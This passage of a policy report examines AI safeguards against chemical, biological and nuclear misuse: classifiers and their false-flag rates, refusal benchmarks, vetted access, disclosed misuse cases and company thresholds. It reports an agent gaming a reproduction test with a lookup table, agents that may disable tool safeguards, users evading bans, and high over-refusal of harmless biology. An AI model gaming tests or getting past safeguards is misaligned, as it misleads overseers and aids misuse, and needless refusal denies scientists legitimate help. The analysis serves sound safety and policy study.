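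Maiwald and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point because their models generalised little from one group of viruses to another. But they tested only models of modest size, and two of the researchers, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the BDL proposal. The team's $80 recovery used data that are already public, which the proposal would not restrict. The case for the proposal therefore depends on whether the most dangerous abilities require data not yet published, which GovAI considers unclear.

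Small laboratories could not afford secure computing for AI training, so Bloomfield and colleagues want it built with public money. They concede that the system will last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. US politics may also be an obstacle. Axios contrasts the proposal with the Trump administration's push to move fast on AI, including its Genesis Mission to train systems on very large scientific datasets.

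### Agents that operate biological tools

Running a biological model takes skill, and this has been an accidental safeguard that general AI agents could remove. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026 by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, sets out the risks of combining the two, drawing on experts from inside and outside the Forum's member companies. It argues that testing an agent and a biological tool separately can miss what they can do together.

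The brief sorts the risks into two categories. Agents may **lower the barriers to entry** by reducing the expertise needed to use existing biological tools, which would mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm. They may also **raise the ceiling of harm** by helping skilled people do things that would otherwise be impractical. The Frontier Model Forum also raises the possibility that agents might carry out more of the work with little human involvement, which would make misuse harder to notice or interrupt.

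The two main risks need different tests. A trial with novices, like the one in Cambridge, could show whether barriers are falling but would reveal little about experts working at the limits of the field. The brief calls its concerns preliminary and reports no experiments of its own. There is more evidence for the first risk than the second. A RAND assessment cited in the brief found that agents could already choose and operate some biological tools in initial tests.

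The Frontier Model Forum says that building safeguards into each tool is unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. It suggests combining controls on the general model, the software that runs the agent, the tools and the computing services. It also supports controlling datasets and screening DNA orders. This spreads responsibility well beyond the companies that fund the Forum, but the developer of a closed agent can at least see what its system does with a biological tool.

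Agents could also weaken controls on access to the tools, by rebuilding one that its maker has kept private. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested this in October. They asked four AI systems to recreate selected functions of three biological or chemical design tools. Each attempt had 12 hours, one specialised chip and no internet access. The agents got the training data and either the summary or the full text of the paper that described the tool, but no code. The researchers compared the results with the originals:

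reproduction fidelity = rebuilt tool's score ÷ original tool's score

For the simplest tool, whose code has never been public, all four systems averaged between 99% and 102%, even with only the summary. For a more complex tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% with the summary and 110% with the full paper. The other three systems averaged between 77% and 92% with the full paper. An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

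No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. Four of Opus 5's six attempts scored below 10%, and the best reached 60% with suspiciously similar designs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, but it returned known structures from a lookup table instead of building a working model.

The agents were aiming at a single measure that the original developers had not focused on, so the scores above 100% do not mean that the agents improved on the originals. The code for two of the tools is public, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that the systems had memorised some of it. Memorisation can't fully explain the results, since the agents did best on the tool with no public code.

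Keeping code private is therefore weak protection for a simple tool whose method is public. The experiment is less informative about keeping data private, because the researchers gave every agent the original training data. An agent without that data would first have had to find or produce a substitute.

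## Refusals, classifiers and monitoring of use

The developer of a closed model can also try to keep dangerous knowledge from users by screening requests and answers. Screening does not change what the model knows, and the developer can tighten or loosen it after release. But it has to work on live traffic, where nearly everyone who asks about viruses or reactors has an ordinary reason.

### From the request to the account

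A closed model may itself refuse a worrying question about virology, because its developer has trained it to. It can take the whole conversation into account, and it can give general background instead of the details. However, its judgement is uneven. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same request on different days. The model also has little information about users beyond what they choose to tell it.

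A classifier checks a model's answers separately from the model, so if a user gets the model to answer, the classifier can still block the answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's staff write rules about what to allow, produce training examples from them and train the classifier on those examples. But the classifier has to decide within moments, usually from one conversation, and its rules can't cover every kind of legitimate work.

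Classifiers can also screen requests before they reach the model. Anthropic used them this way with Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The system either refused flagged requests or sent them to a weaker model. This caused trouble for outside testers because one Anthropic product recorded the switch only in a separate log, and testers who didn't check it could mistake the weaker model's answers for Fable 5's.

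Reviewing flagged conversations together provides some of the context that a single conversation lacks. For example, a sudden rise in alarming questions may be a response to something in the news. This review is slower, so a harmful answer may already have reached the user. It also misses anything that was never flagged, unless the company samples other traffic.

Finally, the company can restrict the account, close it or pass information to the authorities. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists threat intelligence, access controls, rapid response and a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, alongside its classifiers and later monitoring. Closing an account blocks the user rather than a single message, so a mistake does more harm, because a wrongly banned laboratory loses the model for all its work. A banned user may also open another account.

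Safeguards work best together when they fail on different requests. If a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests, a classifier catches 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both (0.2 × 0.05). In practice, a request that the model wrongly treats as harmless will probably get past the classifier too. If the classifier catches only half of the dangerous requests that the model answers, 10% get through, ten times as many.

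### Why most flags are false

Because dangerous conversations are so rare, only a small share of an accurate classifier's flags may be correct. That share depends on three things:

correct share = dangerous conversations caught ÷ (dangerous conversations caught + harmless conversations × false-positive rate)

A hypothetical service has five million conversations a day, 20 of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 19 of those 20. These figures are invented because no company publishes the real ones.

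| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 19 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 19 | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 19 | 4% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 19 | 28% |

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, which would be an excellent result in most tests, more than 99% of its flags are false. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 263,000.

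The classifier is still useful at 0.1%. A flagged conversation is nearly 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as one chosen at random. If a second review clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones, about 50 false flags and 17 correct ones remain, so roughly a quarter of the flags that reach an investigator are correct. The second review would also wrongly clear two dangerous conversations that the classifier had caught.

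The share of flags that are wrong also suggests how severe each response should be. A company can send a question to a weaker model on thin evidence, because doing so causes little harm if the flag is wrong. But closing an account because of one such flag would nearly always punish an innocent user.

### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented classifier for weapons knowledge came from a collaboration between Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), announced in August 2025. After testing Claude models in a secure environment for a year, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it, so Anthropic could use their expertise without seeing the secrets behind it.

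Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the agency couldn't reveal classified information and Anthropic didn't want to hand over users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and tested it again.

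In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the tool had labeled harmful, but has since been corrected.

The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contained few harmless prompts. All the errors were misses, so the published percentages show roughly how the prompts were divided:

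share of concerning prompts = overall error rate ÷ miss rate = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 80 of them, or roughly a quarter, were benign.

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 has about a 92% chance of making no errors on 80 harmless prompts. One that wrongly flags one in 100 still has about a 45% chance. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in *n* independent tests rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 3 ÷ *n*. For 80 prompts that limit is nearly 4%, which in the invented service would mean almost 200,000 false flags a day if every conversation were about nuclear subjects. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error.

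More prompts would help only if they resembled real conversations. Anthropic took the clean result as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But the company reported in the same announcement that the classifier, by then running on some of Claude's traffic, had wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. When Anthropic's software reviewed several flagged conversations together, it correctly identified them as discussion of current events.

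Anthropic says the classifier performs well in real use but gives no error rates for that use. Its main example of a correct flag involves its own testers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This is fair evidence that the system works at all, but weaker evidence that it catches users who word their prompts carefully.

More basically, the classifier may not protect anything. The journalist Matthew Gault (*Anthropic Has a Plan*, 2025) asked specialists about this for the magazine WIRED. One of them, Heidy Khlaaf, has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets,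 the classifier has nothing to protect.

Khlaaf is right that blocking an answer the model could not have given adds no safety, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens. But the objection depends on dangerous nuclear knowledge being found only in secret documents. Howard Morland said he had assembled his article on the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, which suggests otherwise. A classifier can also flag someone who is trying to develop a weapon, even if the model's answers are useless to them. The nuclear classifier is easier to justify as a way of noticing such people than as a way of protecting secrets.

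### How much models refuse

For biology, an outside organisation has compared refusals across the industry. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten major developers, released between 2022 and 2026. The benchmark has 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with PhDs and approved by consensus after three rounds of review. SecureBio sorts them into three tiers:

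- 249 prompts about the narrow set of highest-risk topics, which a model should refuse for everyone
- 149 about legitimate research that someone could misuse, which a model should refuse for the public but allow for verified researchers
- 144 about harmless biology, including questions that come close to risky subjects, which a model should always answer

According to *BioTIER*, the paper that describes the benchmark, the prompts vary in length, tone and directness so that a model can't do well merely by reacting to alarming words. A model gets one score for refusing prompts in the first two tiers and another for answering those in the third. The second score matters because a model that refused every prompt would get full marks on the first.

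The share of prompts refused in the first two tiers ranged from under 10% to almost all, depending on the model. Many of the models that seldom refused were old or small. No open-weight model refused even half, and the strongest safeguards were concentrated in a few capable closed models. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in ability, and concludes that their safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are free to download.

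That conclusion holds for anyone who can run or rent such a model, though a four-month lead may matter more if the newest models are the first that can really help. The finding about open-weight models is also out of date. In November 2026, Reflection reported that its open-weight Beam model refused 64.6% of the prompts, the second-highest share among the 13 models it compared. But this score applies only to the unaltered model.

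The combined refusal score can also mislead. A model that refused every prompt in the highest-risk tier and none in the second would score 63%, and so would a model that refused 63% of the prompts in each tier. The first model would be much safer, and more useful to scientists. BioTIER covers only biology, and it doesn't yet grade the quality of answers, so an old model that replies to a dangerous question with nonsense counts as failing to refuse, just like a new one that replies correctly. SecureBio plans to add other languages, chemical, radiological and nuclear subjects, and deliberate attempts to get past safeguards.

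Refusals can change considerably after a model's release. SecureBio reported in November that the share of dangerous prompts refused by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46% to 74% while SecureBio was preparing its paper. After the increase, nearly all the refusals came from a classifier-like block in Google's system rather than the model itself, and the model still answered harmless questions as often as before. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell over the same period. Regular testing since then has shown Grok 4.7's score falling from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later.

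The figures in a system card may therefore no longer be accurate a few months later. A developer can strengthen a closed model's protections for every user at once, as Google apparently did, but can weaken them just as easily, and users may have no way of knowing.

### When harmless questions are blocked

In its first comparison, SecureBio found little over-refusal, or refusal of harmless questions. Many models answered every harmless question, and even the worst answered 75%. Most mistakes involved questions close to the boundary with dangerous knowledge. Google's change also suggests that a developer can block more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones. SecureBio concludes that blocking dangerous requests and answering harmless ones conflict less than people assume, and that defining the boundary better would reduce the conflict further.

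The problem has since looked worse in the most capable models. SecureBio found that on October 29, 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts, about half the lowest share in the earlier comparison. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so the model would probably refuse far fewer of a typical student's questions. But a toxicologist or virologist may work near that boundary every day.

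Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help, and the company did not yet have a precise classifier. It released the model with a very broad classifier, instead of delaying the launch for weeks or months, so that people in other fields could use it. Users whose biology questions set off the classifier got answers from the less capable Opus 5.

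The company says it blocks some harmless questions as a safety margin. The classifier stops some content that is very probably benign, as well as content that the company's rules class as harmful or dual-use. A wide margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through because it looks slightly more innocent than the examples the classifier learned from. The company can narrow the margin as the classifier gets better at distinguishing dangerous requests from benign ones.

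In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from specialists, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model in its tests. If that figure is right, most of the requests that the classifier stopped at launch were ones that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither account reports how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use content, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

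The August changes mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use the company's less capable Opus models for now. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest benefits will come in biology and medicine, but its safeguards prevented the people most likely to produce those benefits from using its best public model for this work.

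### Access for vetted researchers

Developers address this problem by varying the safeguards by user. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.1. Scientists get access to Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program that Anthropic set up with the US government, and all safeguards unrelated to their research stay in place. At first only some US organisations had access. The newer Mythos 5.2 is also restricted to vetted organisations, and life scientists can apply through the same programme.

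OpenAI offers organisations two routes to its models for biological work. The first gives access to a specialised research model, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026 for qualified companies in the United States and opened in September to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. The second route gives access to the company's ordinary models.

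OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets conditions for that second route that resemble those of a laboratory that handles dangerous materials. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research must fit their institution's mission. They also confirm on the form that they have channels for reporting misconduct, checks on insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund.

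A company that vets its users learns things about them that no classifier can extract from a message, so it can answer a known vaccine laboratory's questions without loosening its rules for everyone else.

Vetting is less useful against a trusted scientist who turns to misuse, or someone who takes over that scientist's account, because either would get the model's full help. This is presumably why OpenAI asks about insiders. Vetting also favours large institutions. An independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have good reasons to use the model but no compliance officer to name on a form. Companies decide who qualifies, with the US government involved in Anthropic's case, so access for scientists in other countries may depend as much on foreign policy as on their conduct.

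Monitoring users after they are approved requires records of what they do, which many customers don't want to share. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. After businesses complained, Anthropic developed a system in which the customer stores the data and, by default, carries out any human review itself. This protects trade secrets and should still catch an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, but it is a weaker check if the organisation itself is misusing the model.

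### The September 2026 cases

The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are rare public evidence of how these layers work together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the users as working scientists who had evaded the company's ban on use from certain countries and, in some cases, obscured the purpose of their research. Anthropic closed the accounts and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly because naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them.

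The layers had mixed results. In one case, the classifier blocked the request, and the block led investigators to a wider group of users. In another, the classifiers on stronger models restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave only limited help. In the remaining three, the classifier let most or all of the work through. Anthropic says it intended this in at least two cases, because it had built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were studying something else.

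One of those three cases involved Opus 5, the model that answers biology questions that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer. Passing a request to a weaker model therefore reduces the help a user can get but does not remove it, and the remaining help grows with each new generation of weaker models.

In the first case, the operator of the service was back within days of the account closures, and some requests that Claude would have refused went to other companies' more permissive models. One company's refusals protect the public only to the extent that its competitors also refuse, which supports SecureBio's case for a shared minimum standard.

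Anthropic closed several of the accounts for breaking its location rules, so it didn't have to prove what the scientists intended. But those rules would not have applied to a researcher doing identical work in a permitted country. For such cases, the company argues that classifiers have to be combined with evidence about accounts and institutions, some data retention, and trusted access for the most sensitive abilities. Anthropic sells that kind of access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the three cases that passed the classifier support it.

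The disclosures don't prove that anyone was developing a weapon. Anthropic says it is not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether the most worrying research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The scientists themselves might not know either. Anthropic says that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought their work was basic or defensive.

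Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, described the cases to Volz as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published facts support only the description "state-supported scientists doing dual-use research". Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable, which may be sensible policy, since a company can't wait for proof of intent.

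The five cases also do not show how common such use is, or how much of it Anthropic misses. The company calls them its most notable examples, not typical ones. The closest thing to a wider count is a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could cover only users the company had been able to link to those institutions.

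None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company has put stronger safeguards on its newer models. That might explain the absence, but people could also have misused those models without Anthropic noticing. Because the company withheld so much information, outsiders can't check its account of any single case. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected to relying on such efforts at all. He told Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that "right now, we're counting on AI corporations" to block these weapons voluntarily.

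## How test results lead to decisions and legal duties

Many of the safeguards on AI models exist because a company judged that a model needed them. Since 2023 the leading developers have published rules for making that judgement, and California and the European Union have begun to turn such rules into legal duties.

### From a test to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The developer first describes the ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It then tests the model and, if it judges that the model has the ability, applies the safeguards it promised for that level.

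OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such process. Before a release, the company runs automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory trial. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it examines a second report on whether the planned safeguards would reduce the risk enough. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

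OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit, because better software may later get more out of the same model.

Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has crossed a company's threshold for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about its legal duties, explains that some tests can help rule out an ability but cannot establish that a model has it. The company therefore has to use judgement, and the wording of its thresholds leaves a lot of room for it. A critical forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the threshold for helping novices could mean enabling 0.01% of them or all of them. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 1% to 5%, the definition would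 not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Thresholds at four companies

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches the second threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who might number only in the hundreds.

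Amazon has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the threshold in full. Google DeepMind's threshold, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, also covers all four kinds of weapon.

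| Threshold | Whose ability counts | Baseline in the definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | None stated | Current protections or stronger |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | Similar protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic technical training | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before release |
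| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts making a new threat, or a model working without people | None stated | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | None stated | A review of the case for safety before release |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Public tools or research | No release without adequate safeguards |

Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category in 2025, mainly because much nuclear knowledge is secret and the material is hard to get. It promises to strengthen safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could meaningfully help with either type of weapon. But secrecy is a weaker reason to leave out radiological weapons, the only kind for which the four-domain study by Gupta and colleagues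 confirmed material uplift. The same result would not have crossed any threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Chemistry also gets less attention than sharing a category with biology suggests. OpenAI uses biological tests as indicators of chemical ability because it considers biological attacks potentially more severe, a practice that *Mind the Chemical Gap* criticizes.

The companies' commitments also differ in strength. OpenAI promises not to release a "High" model until its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

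In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither misuse nor theft of a model would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. For new weapons, it recommends protections that should stop even well-resourced attackers, but does not say it expects to meet that standard.

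Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The objection has some force because Anthropic itself says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

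OpenAI is revising its rules too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the rewrite followed evidence that the company's Astra model was close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet that threshold. The 2025 framework had anticipated a revision before any model became this capable, so the timing alone isn't suspicious. But a voluntary threshold is a weak constraint if the company can change it as its models approach it.

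### Adding safeguards without proof

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards without having established that their models were dangerous. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show that a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds before releasing it with ordinary protections. Otherwise the model needed a stronger set, known as ASL-3. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold.

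OpenAI had prepared for the same problem, saying in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" capability level. In July 2025, its *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat the new agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, despite lacking definitive evidence. NTI's *Risky Business* calls this a significant, precautionary step.

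The reasoning resembles a decision to buy insurance. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate questions they block. The safeguards are worth adding when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of acting, the company should act once the chance of that loss exceeds 2%. Nobody knows these values precisely, but the loss from a successful biological attack could be so large that waiting for proof makes little sense, and proof from laboratory trials would also arrive late.

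But precaution makes the threshold less informative. A company that can't rule out an ability in one model will usually find it even harder to do so with the next, so before long every leading model counts as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic described a similar difficulty in February 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research, saying that ruling out that a model had crossed it required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Precaution can also seriously hinder users, as scientists found when Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

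### What to compare a model with

Developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, from before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons includes the leading chatbots of 2023. Amazon compares a model with public tools or research, and Reflection compares its Beam model with other open-weight models.

A baseline fixed in the past measures all the help that AI provides, including help that is already freely available. A company that restricts its model on this basis could simply send users to a competitor. The comparison also becomes harder to test over time, because many search engines now include AI-written answers, which a comparison group limited to 2021 tools would have to avoid.

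A baseline that moves with the market measures what one release adds. That is useful to a company deciding whether to publish a model, since it can't withdraw anyone else's. The trouble is that small additions accumulate. If each of *n* releases raises attackers' chance of success by a fraction *r* over the previous best model, then

total increase = (1 + r)ⁿ

If each release raises the chance by 10%, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 and twenty by about 6.7. If every developer regards an increase of less than 20% as immaterial, all twenty releases pass. The process is hard to reverse with open-weight models. But the calculation applies only to models that help more than anything already available, because a weaker model would not change the baseline.

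Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite model was tested with benchmarks and a study with people. Krishna and colleagues report that it scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the expert average. It scored 82% on WMDP's biology questions and 71% on its chemistry questions, and Amazon compared these results with those of its own earlier models. These results did not mean the model had crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns what a non-expert could do with the model.

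Amazon had the firm Nemesys Insights run a study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but gave meaningful uplift in the radiological domain. Amazon then improved its filters and increased its monitoring. Gupta and colleagues, also from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, reported the same pattern of results for an unnamed model. The two papers may describe the same study, though Gupta and colleagues counted 527 participants.

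To its credit, Amazon added safeguards even though it considered the model below its threshold. But Krishna and colleagues present the results in the other three domains as confirmation that the existing safety systems work. This suggests that participants used a version with safeguards on. If so, the study may understate what someone could get by bypassing them. The report also gives no figures from the study, so readers can't tell how close the results in any of the four domains came to the threshold.

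Beam was rated "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons. Reflection defines this as no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. Reflection's four categories of severe risk do not include nuclear or radiological weapons.

Beam ranked eighth of 13 open-weight models on two tests of general biology and tied for third on virology. It came first on a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, with 61%, but four other models scored at least 60%. On WMDP's chemistry questions it scored 62.4%, near the bottom of the range of 58.6% to 78.2%. The small planning trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also gave no sign that Beam helped novices more. The biological rating is reasonable under Reflection's rule. The chemical rating has less support, since the only chemistry results in the report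 come from that multiple-choice test.

The pathogen test shows how much the baseline matters. All 13 models scored at least 48%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam adds almost nothing compared with its rivals, but the whole group might be cause for concern compared with what people had in 2021. Reflection's method cannot detect that.

A moving baseline also rewards carelessness, because the first developer to release a dangerous model makes later ones look harmless. OpenAI tries to limit this effect. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from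 both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

These conditions discourage a race to the bottom, but risk could still accumulate through small increases, since each company could truthfully say that its own increase was not meaningful. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing two comparisons, one with a fixed baseline year and one with current models. Anthropic partly addresses it by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

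### What the law requires

GovAI points out that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws mostly require developers to assess and manage risks, without setting a maximum level of CBRN ability for models.

**The European Union's AI Act** requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply, and CBRN is one of four risks that signatories must address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the code, describes the CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the harm they could do. The duties took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power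 to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and so contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law.

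SB 53's definition of catastrophe covers much smaller events than OpenAI's voluntary one, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the law mainly holds a company to commitments the company wrote itself and can revise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own practices, including those that go beyond the law. Its promise to halt development at the "Critical" level appears in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also handles the law's requirements in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The companies' most demanding promises may be the hardest to enforce because they are outside the documents that address the law's requirements.

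**New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It places similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Members of the US Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier models, but Congress has not enacted any.

Rules on **screening DNA orders** have developed separately. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. It did not regulate sellers directly or cover purchases without federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that includes binding rules.

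### Who checks the results

Developers write their own thresholds, choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgement. Both companies' boards have some oversight, but critics object that the companies are still assessing products they want to sell.

Developers reply that they bring in outsiders. Nemesys Insights and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Amazon's evidence, each in its own field. Such reviewers may know more about weapons or testing than the developer does, but the developer usually chooses them and decides what they see. Nemesys Insights has also worked for Reflection, helping to write the marking scheme for the Beam trial. That experience is useful, but it also means the firm has more than one AI developer as a client.

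To address this conflict of interest, Anthropic's policy bars formal external reviewers from having a financial stake in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Reviewers can see material left out of the public risk report and can publish their disagreements. But a review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information. Crossing a chemical or biological threshold does not make a review compulsory, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time.

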